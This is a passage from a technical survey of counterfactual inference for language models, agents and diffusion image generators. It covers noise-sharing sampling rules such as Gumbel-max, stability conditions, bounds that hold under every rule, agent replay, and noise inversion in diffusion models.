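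$$P(G_j - G_i < \ell_i - \ell_j \text{ for all } j \ne i) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{-(\ell_i - \ell_j)}}$$

Suppose a sampling rule adds noise to the logits, drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on them, and picks the token with the highest total. If the rule gives the softmax probabilities for all possible logits, those probabilities determine the joint distribution of the differences between the tokens' noise terms. These differences alone decide which token is picked before and after a change to the logits, so every such rule gives the same counterfactuals as Gumbel-max.

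The argument doesn't cover rules that use noise differently, such as inverse-CDF sampling. Thurstone's model was also a theory of how people compare options, and a computer program follows it only if a programmer wrote it that way. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mostly on precedent and describe the Gumbel-max rule as a simple and familiar first step.

### Other rules that satisfy stability

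Oberst and Sontag left open whether any other rule satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that others do. They consider a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and ask how likely she would have been to survive with the scans. They treat the joint probabilities of actual and counterfactual outcomes as unknowns instead of choosing a rule, then search for the highest and lowest chance of survival that the known probabilities allow.

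Requiring stability adds constraints to this search, but many solutions besides the Gumbel-max one still satisfy them. For a patient whose cancer was never diagnosed, the added constraints didn't raise the lower bound.

The A, B and C example also shows that stability can permit opposite answers. Both orders of inverse-CDF sampling satisfy it for this edit, but an original C always stays C with the order A, B, C and always becomes B with the order A, C, B, even though C's probability is the same in both models.

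However, these alternatives are stable only for particular sets of probabilities. A language model's sampler has to handle every set of probabilities with a single rule. If we require that rule to be stable for all of them, only the Gumbel-max counterfactuals remain.

To see why, we fix the noise and compare two tokens $i$ and $j$. By stability, the logit difference $\ell_i - \ell_j$ is always larger when the rule picks $i$ than when it picks $j$, so some threshold $c_{ij}$ separates the two cases. The thresholds must add up, with $c_{ij} + c_{jk} = c_{ik}$, because otherwise we could find logits that rule out all three tokens. We can therefore write each threshold as $c_{ij} = g_j - g_i$, with one number $g$ per token, and the rule picks the token with the highest $\ell_i + g_i$. This rule adds noise to the logits, so it gives the Gumbel-max counterfactuals.

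Sinnott and colleagues are therefore right that stability characterises the Gumbel-max coupling if the rule must be stable for every pair of models, but not if it only has to be stable for a single pair. Someone who wants to understand a single edit may see no reason to require stability for every pair.

Lorberbom and colleagues prefer to choose a rule by a measurable goal, such as low variance when estimating a treatment effect. They define a family of rules with adjustable parameters that includes Gumbel-max as a special case. This makes sense when the pairs are used only to estimate an average, because the average is the same under every rule. But low variance is not evidence that a rule correctly describes what a particular text would have been.

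### Cases where stability seems wrong

Haugh and Singal argue that stability can allow the kind of outcome it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment makes the best outcome more likely and leaves the chance of a bad one unchanged:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. Under stability, this patient could still have had the "bad" outcome with treatment, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" but not of "bad". Under the Gumbel-max rule, the chance of this is about 6%.

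Inverse-CDF sampling with the order bad, better, best gives the sensible answer here. Two thirds of these patients stay at "better", one third move up to "best", and nobody moves down. The same could apply to a classifier that rates answers as harmful, borderline or safe, but the words in a vocabulary have no such natural order.

Lally and colleagues object to the Gumbel-max rule on different grounds. In their example, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and a change makes them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The second outcome occurred, so under the change, one of the other two would have occurred instead. The Gumbel-max rule gives the first a probability of 0.35 and the third a probability of 0.65. The third outcome was possible originally and didn't happen, yet the rule makes it more likely than the 0.6 it would have in a fresh draw.

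This happens because the second outcome's win limits how large the noise on the other two can be. The noise then has less influence, so the outcome with the higher logit wins more often.

Lally and colleagues propose a condition called counterfactual monotonicity to exclude such results. It requires that an outcome that occurred be no less likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh draw, and that one that was possible but didn't occur be no more likely. In the example, only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 satisfy it. The Gumbel-max rule always satisfies the first half of the condition but can violate the second.

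### Bounds that hold for every rule

We can calculate the range of answers across all possible sampling rules instead of choosing one. Lally and colleagues do this by sorting noise values by the outcomes they produce. With three tokens and two models, there are nine kinds of noise value, such as "A in the original model and B in the changed one", and rules differ in the probabilities they assign to these kinds. The number of kinds grows exponentially in larger problems, but they proved simple formulas for the bounds.

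Without further assumptions, if the original model picked $i$, the chance that the changed model would have picked $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{\max(0,\, p_i + q_j - 1)}{p_i} \le P(j \mid i) \le \frac{\min(p_i,\, q_j)}{p_i}$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds again, for a single output. In the example with A observed, the bounds narrow as we add assumptions:

| Assumptions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
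| None | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Stability | 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |

The last two rows apply the conditions to every token the original model could have picked. Lally and colleagues apply them only to the outcome that actually occurred, which is a weaker requirement. Under their version, stability rules out nothing if A is observed, because A's probability was multiplied by the smallest factor of the three. With monotonicity added, their formulas give probabilities of 0.3 to 0.6 for A, 0.2 to 0.5 for B and 0 to 0.2 for C.

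This may help explain why stability made little difference in their experiments. In their most unpredictable grid world, the average width of the bounds was 0.646 without assumptions, 0.638 with stability and 0.552 with both conditions. The averages also leave out any outcome whose upper bound is zero, and stability works by ruling outcomes out.

The choice of rule mattered in their simulation of sepsis care, where they compared a policy that looked best under the Gumbel-max rule with one chosen to do well under every rule within the bounds. The average worst-case value over 100 histories was −85 for the Gumbel-max policy and 1,660 for the other.

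Those bounds assume known probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the approach to uncertain probabilities. The extension isn't necessary for an open language model, because anyone can compute the probabilities, but it could matter for a closed model if someone has to estimate its probabilities from samples.

For a whole text, we can multiply the bounds over all positions. The bounds are close together where both models are nearly certain. If 25 tokens each have a probability of 99% in the original model and 98% in the changed one, the chance that the whole text stays the same is between 60% and 78% under any sampling rule. But a single uncertain token, such as the A in our example, can reduce the lower bound to zero. The assumed rule matters most at the few positions where a different token could easily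 have been sampled.

### Beckers's alternative

All these rules assume that noise determines each token. Beckers questions this assumption and distinguishes two readings of a language model. On the literal reading, the model is a program on a deterministic computer, and its random numbers come from a generator whose seed may depend on, say, the time of day. On the idealised reading, each token is drawn truly at random according to the model's probabilities, and nothing further determines which token comes up.

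Beckers considers the idealised reading the intended one. Suppose a program takes its seed from the clock. On the literal reading, what it would have written with another prompt can depend on whether it was run on a Tuesday or a Wednesday, which seems irrelevant to a question about the model.

Beckers defines counterfactuals without noise, using a causal model in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents. An observation shows only what happened given the parents' actual values. In a counterfactual, a variable therefore keeps its observed value if all its parents keep theirs. Otherwise, its value is drawn again from its distribution given the parents' new values.

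In a language model, the prompt is a parent of every token. If the prompt changes, every token therefore gets a fresh draw, and Beckers proves that

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have produced $y^*$ from prompt $x^*$, given that it actually produced $y$ from prompt $x$. The right side is the probability that a new run on $x^*$ produces $y^*$. We can learn what a model would have produced from a different prompt by running it on that prompt, even if it is a commercial model whose sampler outsiders can't inspect. Beckers stresses that the two questions still differ in meaning, since one is about what might have happened and the other is about what does happen.

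Beckers objects that the Gumbel-max approach follows neither reading. It includes the sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but replaces the program's real sampler with another and still treats the result as the same language model. This objection fails when the real sampler already uses the Gumbel-max rule, as Karvonen and colleagues report most modern software does. Beckers also considers the literal reading impractical because a language model does not store its random draws, but the saved generator states that Chatzi and colleagues use provide that record.

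According to Beckers, the only motivation for the Gumbel-max approach is stability, which is possible without it. A "selection function" lists the outcomes that may replace the observed one, and we rescale their new probabilities to add up to one. In the example from Lally and colleagues, stability excludes neither of the two remaining outcomes, so their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Beckers argues that nothing in the observation justifies the Gumbel-max rule's shift to 0.35 and 0.65. This criticism is fair if the sampler is unknown. If the sampler is Gumbel-max, the observation limits the other outcomes' noise, so 0.35 and 0.65 are correct.

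A separate problem with selection functions is that their counterfactuals, taken together, may not match the changed distribution. Suppose a new prompt, rather than an edit, changes the probabilities of A, B and C as before.

| Observed token | Tokens that stability permits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | B, C | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

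Weighting the rows by how often the original prompt produces each token gives B an average probability of 69%, but the model picks B only 50% of the time with the new prompt. A fixed rule with shared noise can't produce this mismatch. Beckers describes stability as a bias added on purpose, so the mismatch may be acceptable for some uses. But it makes the method unsuitable for estimating what share of existing outputs would have changed.

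Beckers argues more convincingly that stability doesn't suit every purpose. People often explain an answer by looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. A rule that keeps outputs close to the original makes such changes harder to find. Beckers suggests a selection function that admits only outputs very different from the original and at least as probable. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. also accept that other rules may suit other purposes.

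### Does the argument apply to a changed model?

Beckers leaves changes to a model's weights for later work. Whether the theorem carries over depends on what we count as a token's parents.

If the weights are a parent of every token, as the prompt is, then any edit to them leads to a fresh draw at every position, so the counterfactual question about a changed model has the same answer as the interventional one. But both published causal models of text generation contain an extra step. For Chatzi and colleagues, the weights and the preceding text determine the token probabilities, and affect the draw only through them. With this step included, Beckers's own definition implies that a token stays the same whenever its probabilities are exactly unchanged.

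The two versions give different answers about edits that leave a text's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the Louvre edit didn't change any of the probabilities in a sentence about a moth. If the weights are a direct parent of every token, the edited model would have drawn the whole sentence again and probably written something else, even though intuitively it would have written the same sentence.

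Beckers gives an example with the same structure, in which 1,000 outcomes are equally likely before and after a change. A fresh run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating the observed outcome, whereas under stability the outcome is certain to stay the same. Beckers uses the example to show how strong an assumption stability is, but it could equally be used to object to treating a fresh run as the counterfactual.

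Philosophers discuss a similar case, Morgenbesser's coin. Someone declines to bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and a friend says that betting on heads would have won. Most people agree, even if they believe the toss was truly random, because betting doesn't affect how a coin lands. An edit that doesn't change any probabilities seems just as irrelevant to the draw.

In actual software, the random numbers exist in the computer's memory, and someone can save and reuse them. This makes it a weak defence of fresh runs to say that if sampling is truly random, nothing settles what a second draw would have been. The intuition therefore seems right for language models as people run them, but it doesn't favour the Gumbel-max rule in particular, since every fixed rule picks the same token from the same probabilities and noise.

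Treating the probabilities as the only parent fits the intuition but makes the answer jump suddenly. If an edit leaves A's probability at exactly 50%, an observed A always stays. If the edit lowers it to 49.99%, the model draws again, and A stays only about half the time. Under the Gumbel-max rule, A would still stay at least 99.96% of the time if the total variation distance is 0.01 percentage points. It is hard to see why such a tiny edit should matter so much. There seems to be no published reply to Beckers on these points.

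### Choosing a rule in practice

If the program's real sampler is known, one should use it, even if another rule preserves more of the text. Some programs divide each token's probability by a random number from an exponential distribution and pick the token with the largest result. This is equivalent to the Gumbel-max rule, because the negative logarithm of an exponential random number has a Gumbel distribution.

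If the program used inverse-CDF sampling, the replay needs the same vocabulary order. We can then easily infer unrecorded noise by drawing a number uniformly from the observed token's interval at each position. The replay picks the token whose interval under the changed model contains that number.

If the sampler is unknown, it helps to separate what holds under every rule from what depends on the choice of rule. For example, if the changed model gives an observed token zero probability, that token would have changed under every rule, but its replacement may be uncertain. In our example, with A observed, A would have stayed at most 60% of the time under any rule and exactly 60% under a stable one. The Gumbel-max rule makes B the more likely replacement, but under some stable couplings the replacement is always C.

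For longer texts, one can compare the Gumbel-max rule with inverse-CDF sampling under several random vocabulary orders. This comparison on Ravfogel and colleagues' Wikipedia texts would show how much the measured side effects of MEMIT and steering depend on the rule. If the results differed widely, the bounds for individual tokens would show which positions caused the difference.

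## Counterfactuals about meaning and about agents' actions

Under any sampling rule, a replay reuses the noise that was used to sample each token, which makes the original words more likely to recur. But people often want to know whether a model would have made the same choice, and the same word can mean different choices in different contexts.

Suppose a language model handles complaints for a shop by picking a letter from a list of options. In this invented case, the shop rewrites its prompt and happens to list the options in a different order:

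| Letter | Meaning, old prompt | Probability | Meaning, new prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refund | 0.4 | Refuse | 0.3 |
| B | Replace | 0.2 | Refund | 0.5 |
| C | Refuse | 0.4 | Replace | 0.2 |

The model picked A under the old prompt, where A meant giving the customer a refund, but under the new prompt A means refusing one. If we replay the decision under the new prompt with the Gumbel-max rule, reusing the original noise, the model picks A again 68% of the time. In a fresh run under the new prompt, it picks A 30% of the time. Reusing the noise from a decision to give a refund therefore makes a refusal more than twice as likely.

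Edoardo Pona and colleagues at King's College London raise this problem in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. In their example, a player in a text game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear in one scene but facing a lion in another. If someone changes the model but keeps the prompt, the options in the prompt keep their meanings, so this mismatch can arise only after the two models' texts diverge.

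### Inferring the noise behind a category

Pona and colleagues propose "abstract counterfactuals", which carry over the kind of output rather than its words.

1. Map the original output to a category, such as "helps the customer" or "refuses".
2. Infer the noise that led to this category under the original conditions.
3. Use that noise with the changed prompt or model to predict the counterfactual category $y'$.
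4. Generate an output $a'$ that fits this category.

If $s'$ stands for the changed conditions, the last step draws the output from

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid a', s')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}$$

In the shop, the probability of helping rises from 0.6 to 0.7. With two categories and the Gumbel-max rule, a model that helped before would therefore always help again. Step 4 then samples either a refund or a replacement in their new proportions, 71% and 29%.

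The published formulas put the noise of step 2 in the classification of the output. In the shop example, the output determines the category, so there is no such noise to infer, and the method, taken literally, would return a fresh sample. To avoid this, one has to assume a sampling rule for the category itself, as the calculation above does, and the answer depends on that rule.

The method also fails to reliably reproduce the original output when nothing is changed. Under the old prompt, a refund would come back as a replacement a third of the time, because only the category carries over. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that they infer outcomes for a group rather than an individual output. The method is therefore suited to asking whether the model would still have helped, but not what a particular text would have been.

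The choice of categories can matter as much as the choice of sampling rule. Here are the answers for the same refund under several groupings:

| What carries over | Refund | Replace | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model helps | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| The exact decision | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether the shop ships a product | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| The letter | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| Nothing (a fresh run) | 50% | 20% | 30% |

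All of these are consistent with the new prompt's probabilities. Pona and colleagues prove that abstract counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, match the ordinary outputs under the changed conditions. Output data therefore can't show which grouping is right, so someone has to decide what the question is about.

### Tests on games and generated text

In the first test, OLMo-1B, a small open model, played MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for harmful behaviour such as deception and stealing. In one scene it picked option 0, which led to physical harm. In a second scene, abstract counterfactuals made the harmful options more likely, while token replay favoured option 0. The second scene had an extra option with no recorded noise, so the researchers had to set its noise to zero. These scenes are illustrations and don't provide an overall success rate.

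The other two tests were quantitative. One used the 250 biographies from the gender-steered GPT2-XL. In the other, the group replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and examined the emotion in the continuation. The categories came either from a classifier trained on human labels or from GPT-4o mini, which grouped sampled texts by topic.

The table compares abstract counterfactuals with token replay. "Category changed" is the share of cases in which the most likely counterfactual category differed from the original one. "Category favoured" is the share in which the original category was more likely than in fresh samples.

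| Change and model | Source of categories | Category changed, abstract vs token | Category favoured, abstract vs token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, GPT2-XL | Trained on professions | 4% vs 40% | 98% vs 59% |
| Steering, GPT2-XL | GPT-4o mini | 12% vs 38% | 98% vs 73% |
| Prompt, GPT2-XL | Trained on emotions | 2% vs 32% | 96% vs 68% |
| Prompt, GPT2-XL | GPT-4o mini | 27% vs 54% | 87% vs 48% |
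| Prompt, Llama 3.2 1B | Trained on emotions | 5% vs 37% | 97% vs 67% |
| Prompt, Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-4o mini | 41% vs 67% | 75% vs 47% |

The good scores for abstract counterfactuals are unsurprising, because the method selects texts by the same categories that the measures check. The token replay scores are more informative. In two rows, token replay favoured the original category only about half the time, as we would expect if the token noise carried almost no information about the topic.

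The group also compared the meanings of several counterfactuals of the same original. In 72% to 82% of cases, the abstract counterfactuals were more similar to each other than the token replays were.

The category labels are uncertain. The emotion classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63. In one published example, the original biography describes a reporter. The token replay adds a law degree, and the classifier labels this a change from journalist to attorney. But in the replay she also manages a weekly column, so she still seems to be a journalist.

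Pona and colleagues treat a changed profession as an unwanted side effect of steering. Their method avoids most such changes without undoing the steering, as it produced a mix of male and female pronouns similar to that under token replay. But a developer studying how steering affects professions would want to see those changes.

The method needs many samples, because it estimates the category probabilities from generated texts and then searches for texts in the required category. If only 1% of the changed model's texts belong to a category, finding one takes about 100 attempts on average. Generating the counterfactuals took about four hours for each combination of model, categories and dataset, and training each classifier took another hour. But the method needs only the model's outputs, so unlike hindsight sampling it works with commercial models whose logits aren't available.

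### An agent and its surroundings

An agent is a language model that acts, for instance by running commands, and then reads the results. A different action can lead to a different result, which changes what the model reads and writes from then on. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, by Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, describes one round of this as

$$A = f_A(X, U_A), \qquad Z = f_Z(A, U_Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)$$

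Here $X$ is the user's request, $A$ the agent's commands, $Z$ the environment's response and $Y$ the agent's report. Each step has its own noise: action noise $U_A$, environment noise $U_Z$ and report noise $U_Y$.

In one application, an operator asks a language model in plain words to configure a 5G base station. The model turns the request into settings, the network returns data speeds and delays, and the model writes a report. The operator then wonders what would have happened if the request had been different. The same equations can also describe a change to the model, which would replace $f_A$ and $f_Y$.

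Only the environment noise is unrecorded. To infer it, Farzaneh and colleagues run a simulator of the phone network many times with known noise and train a small neural network to estimate the noise from the settings and the response. To answer the operator's question, they replay the commands with the recorded action noise, run the simulator with the inferred environment noise, and generate the report with the recorded report noise.

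The "real" network in the tests was a computer model, so the group could rerun it with the same seed to get the true counterfactual. The simulator was a simplified version of that model that left out rapid changes in signal strength. The agent was Llama 3 8B-Instruct. The table gives results for 100 test cases, in which the new request changed settings such as the number of phones or the amount of traffic.

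| Method | Error in speed | Error in delay | Correlation with true speed | Closest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with inferred environment noise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 92% |
| Fresh run on the "real" network | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 8% |
| Fresh run on the simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0% |

The last column shows how often GPT-4 judged a method's report closest to the true one. The replay did better than a fresh run on the "real" network, even though the replay used only the simplified simulator. Knowing how the network had behaved on that occasion helped more than having an exact model of it. However, the simulator used the same software and layout as the network it imitated, and a simulator of an actual city would probably be less accurate. The group tested four levels of realism in the simulator, and the errors fell with each increase in realism.

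### What the guarantee covers

Farzaneh and colleagues also offer a guarantee, which applies to a set of reports rather than a single one. The program generates candidates and keeps those that score well enough and differ enough from the ones it already has. It stops when the best score is high enough. Three thresholds, together called $\lambda$, control these decisions. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the chance that the final set contains no report close enough to the truth. The method picks thresholds $\hat\lambda$ so that

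$$P(R(\hat\lambda) \le \epsilon) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where the user chooses the tolerated miss rate $\epsilon$ and the risk $\delta$ that the calibration data were misleading. If no thresholds pass, the method gives no answer.

To choose the thresholds, the program counts misses on cases whose true counterfactual is available. With 150 such cases, a tolerated miss rate of 10% and a risk of 5%, a single choice of thresholds passes if it produces at most 8 misses. Testing many choices at once requires a stricter limit. In the experiments, the actual miss rate stayed close to the tolerated one.

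The guarantee holds on average over similar cases, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular set is right. A language-model judge decided what counted as "close enough". The main obstacle is getting calibration data, because true counterfactuals require rerunning the environment with the same randomness. Nobody can do that for a live phone network, and calibrating on a simulation gives a guarantee only about the simulation.

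### Why recording the model's noise is not enough

*CausalFlow* (2026) points out that changing one step of an agent's run requires rerunning all later steps, because they depend on earlier responses. If the agent's environment is random, the replay must also reuse the environment's random draws. Suppose a tool fails at random 20% of the time. If the replay draws these failures afresh, the outcome of a given call differs from the original 32% of the time. Over five calls, at least one outcome differs 85% of the time, even if the model is unchanged.

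Saving the state of the surroundings may not capture this randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed. They restored each one with the original run's seed and continued with a fixed sequence of decisions, without a language model. The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states were exact copies, but they did not record how far the random number generator had advanced. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved that position, all 24 continuations matched.

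Two obvious checks would have missed the error. Five restored copies of each state always matched because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final grade for the task never changed. The reliable check, as with a text, is a replay with nothing changed.

Other sources of randomness are harder to record. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran the correct solution to each of several thousand programming tasks three times and discarded tasks whose test results varied. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in another, often because of time zones or the order in which a program read its data. Three runs can still miss unreliable tests, since a test that fails at random one time in 20 gives the same result in all three runs 86% of the time.

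Li and colleagues also froze the versions of all software packages and recorded websites' responses. But the recording covers only requests made during recording, so if a changed agent requests a page that wasn't recorded, their system reports an error.

If one can restore an agent's state but not its randomness, one can still run the agent many times from that point and report how often each outcome occurs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this to find the step that caused a failure. The tool keeps the earlier actions, redraws one action and lets the agent continue with fresh draws. The result is an interventional answer about runs that start from that point, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "counterfactual".

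Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new draw still clearly changes the outcome. Sharing random numbers between the branches would better separate the effects of different steps, but Shah leaves this to future work because the branches soon contain different text. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) links the draws of two branches to estimate their average difference more precisely.

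### When nobody can rerun the surroundings

If an agent has sent an email or moved money, no one can restore the world to the moment before, but some counterfactual questions can still have exact answers. If the recorded responses depend only on the agent's commands, and not on timing, for example, they still apply as long as the changed model issues the same commands as the original. We can therefore replay the changed model against the log up to its first different command. If that difference occurs at the command that sent the email, the replay shows that the changed model would not have sent it at that point, but not what would have happened afterward.

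Beyond that point, one option is to learn a model of the surroundings from past runs. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simple computer game in which a dinosaur must jump over or duck under random obstacles. An ordinary learned model generates new obstacles when it predicts what would have followed a jump. The paper's "counterfactual world model" starts from the observed run and changes only what the jump affects. Its error in reproducing the obstacles was 2.34, against 9.57 for the ordinary model.

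Kim and colleagues prove that any causal model that fits the environment gives the right average for training an agent, but a claim about one past run still depends on which model they choose.

The alternative is to calculate bounds, as Lally and colleagues do for environments with known probabilities. Suppose an agent used a payment tool that works 80% of the time, and it failed. The changed agent would have used another tool that works 90% of the time. The first tool fails in 20% of cases and the second in only 10%, so the second would have worked in at least half of the cases where the first failed, and possibly in all of them. The bounds Lally and colleagues calculated had an average width of only 0.10 in the more predictable version of their grid world, even without any assumptions about the noise.

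The probabilities for an agent's surroundings usually come from logs and are uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* extends the bounds to this case. If the logs only narrow the second payment tool's success rate to between 85% and 95%, the lower bound in the example falls from 50% to 25%. The paper also describes a search for the fewest changed actions that would have led to a good enough expected result under every model consistent with the data.

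## Asking the two questions of image generators

Many image generators produce a whole picture at once instead of token by token. Suppose a developer edits such a model to stop it from imitating a certain painter. The developer can answer the interventional question, how often the edited model still imitates the painter, by generating new pictures from fresh noise. Answering the counterfactual question, what one existing picture would have looked like after the edit, requires the noise that produced that picture.

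### From noise to picture

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to separate images from random noise mixed into them. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise, an array of independent draws from a normal distribution, and removes some of the noise at each step until only an image remains.

Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, describe a common version called rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line:

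$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt, and predicts $\varepsilon - x$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts at $t = 1$ and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches $t = 0$.

These steps use no new randomness, so the model, prompt and starting noise determine the picture. We replay it by giving the changed model the same prompt and starting noise. DDIM, a widely used sampler for diffusion models, is deterministic in the same way.

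Suppose, for example, that an image has only two pixels, and the original model draws the brightness of each independently from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. An edit raises the mean to 120 and lowers the standard deviation to 10. An ideal deterministic sampler turns the noise values 1.5 and 0.5 into brightnesses of $100 + 20 \times 1.5 = 130$ and $100 + 20 \times 0.5 = 110$. With the same noise, the edited model produces 135 and 125.

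Other samplers are stochastic and add fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$ at each step:

$$x_{\text{next}} = m(x_t, t) + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $m$ is computed by the network and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of new noise. A replay then needs the noise from every step, or the random seed that produced it. Deterministic and stochastic samplers can generate pictures with the same distribution but still give different counterfactuals, so a replay should use the sampler that made the original.

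### Recovering the noise from a picture

If nobody recorded the noise, we can run a deterministic sampler backwards. This is called inversion, or DDIM inversion if the sampler is DDIM. We start from the finished picture at $t = 0$ and follow the network's predictions up to $t = 1$. In the two-pixel example, a brightness of 130 can only have come from a noise value of $(130 - 100)/20 = 1.5$.

A deterministic image sampler turns each noise array into a different picture, so the counterfactual is a single picture even without a record of the noise. A text whose draws are lost has a distribution of counterfactuals, because many noise values lead to the same token.

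In practice, inversion is only approximate. Each generating step uses the network's prediction at the noisier end of the step, but when we run the sampler backwards, we only have its prediction at the less noisy end. Suppose we scale the brightness in the example so that its standard deviation is half that of the noise, and use the simplest stepping rule. If we invert a brightness of 130 and regenerate it with the unchanged model, we get about 114 with four steps, 128.3 with 50 steps and 129.9 with 1,000 steps. The 1.7-unit error with 50 steps would hide an edit that changed the brightness by one unit.

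Inverting a picture and regenerating it with the original model shows how large this reconstruction error is for that picture. The error is often larger than the stepping rule alone would cause, because many text-to-image models work on a compressed version of the picture. Recovering the noise then requires compressing the finished picture again, which loses some detail.

With a stochastic sampler, the picture no longer determines the noise. We can add noise to the picture step by step until nothing of it remains, which gives one possible series of intermediate images. The noise at each step is then

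$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{x_{\text{next}} - m(x_t, t)}{\sigma_t}$$

As with hindsight sampling for text, each repetition gives different noise, so a claim about one picture needs several repetitions, and a replay on the original model can't reveal that the prompt was wrong.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues stress that running a network backwards, called inversion, guarantees nothing by itself. If the network generated the picture, inversion approximately recovers the noise that produced it. But inversion also returns noise for a photograph or a brain scan, which no network generated. As with a student's essay, that noise belongs to an imagined history in which the network generated the image.

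Vishnubhatla and colleagues also test a method that skips inversion and moves the picture directly, by the difference between the network's predictions for the old and new descriptions. If the two descriptions are the same, the difference is zero and the picture comes back unchanged, however few steps the program takes. The method therefore passes the no-change check without recovering any noise.

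### The same noise in separately trained models

An edited model is mostly the same network as the original, so we might expect both to turn the same noise into similar pictures. Separately trained diffusion models also do this, which is more surprising.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity face photographs, then started both networks in each pair from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced faces from their own training sets, so the results differed. With 100,000 images each, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set.

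Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The models differed in architecture and training method, but all used deterministic samplers. For each pair of models, the group gave both models the same 10,000 noise arrays and counted how often the two resulting pictures scored above 0.6 on a similarity measure designed to detect copies. Even for the least similar pair of models, this happened about 70% of the time. The group notes that stochastic samplers can produce the same kind of agreement if the models share the noise at every step.

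Part of the explanation may be that diffusion models rely heavily on simple statistics. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that, for much of the denoising process, a trained network behaves almost as if the images followed a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the training data. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same averages and correlations, so networks trained on them would be similar.

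However, when Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of pictures, networks with different types of architecture agreed much less than networks of the same type.

The group also tested fine-tuning by training a model on CIFAR-100, a related collection, and then fine-tuning only its attention layers on part of CIFAR-10. It compared this model with one trained from scratch on the same part. Fine-tuning reduced the agreement between the two models when the training set was small enough to memorise, but made little difference when it was large. This comparison doesn't show how far fine-tuning changed the pictures that the pretrained model would have made.

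### Retraining without chosen images

Shared noise also helps researchers study which training images a generated picture depends on. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines influence counterfactually, so that a set of training images influenced a picture if a model trained without them could no longer produce that picture.

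The group finds such images by adjusting the model so that it "unlearns" the generated picture, then looking for the training images that the model now handles worse. It tested this on 110 pictures from a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each picture, it removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs that seemed most influential, trained a new model from scratch, and ran it with the original prompt and noise. The table shows how similar the new pictures were to the originals according to CLIP, a network that compares the content of images. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

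| How the group chose the photographs to remove | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Most similar to the picture (DINO image features) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Unlearning method | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The first row is essential because retraining involves random draws, such as the network's initial weights. Removing random photographs alone lowers the similarity to 0.79, so only the further fall to 0.73 is due to the choice of the 500 photographs. The second row shows that removing similar-looking photographs has almost the same effect as the unlearning method.

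These averages don't show that a particular picture depended on particular photographs. The standard errors imply that similarity varied from picture to picture by about 0.1, which is more than the average effect of removing 500 chosen photographs. A claim about one picture would require retraining several times with and without the chosen photographs and comparing the results.

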